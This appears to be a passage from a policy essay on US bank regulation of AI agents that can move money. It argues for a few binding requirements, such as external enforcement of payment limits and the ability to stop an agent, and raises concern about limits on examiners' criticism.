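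The usual argument against detailed rules is that they would soon be out of date. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly. The American Bankers Association, the industry's trade group, welcomed the April guidance because it left room for responsible innovation. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight for low-risk uses of AI. In September, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

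The reply is convincing against rules that require a particular filter or benchmark, since attackers and models change quickly. It is much weaker against rules that require software outside the model to enforce payment limits, or require the bank to be able to stop its agent. The US requirement that brokers block orders above set limits predates trading agents built on language models. Article 35 has applied since 2018 without naming any particular kind of AI. It has lasted partly because it requires an assessment and leaves the choice of safeguards open, so it would not set a passing standard for banks either.

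It therefore looks feasible to set a few binding requirements for agents that can move money and leave the details to guidance. Until such requirements exist, much depends on how readily examiners criticise a bank with weak controls. Regulators have recently adopted policies that raise the threshold for issuing and escalating such criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked them to drop those policies. If the policies stay, an examiner could use the framework to find a dangerous payment agent and still have trouble making the bank fix it.
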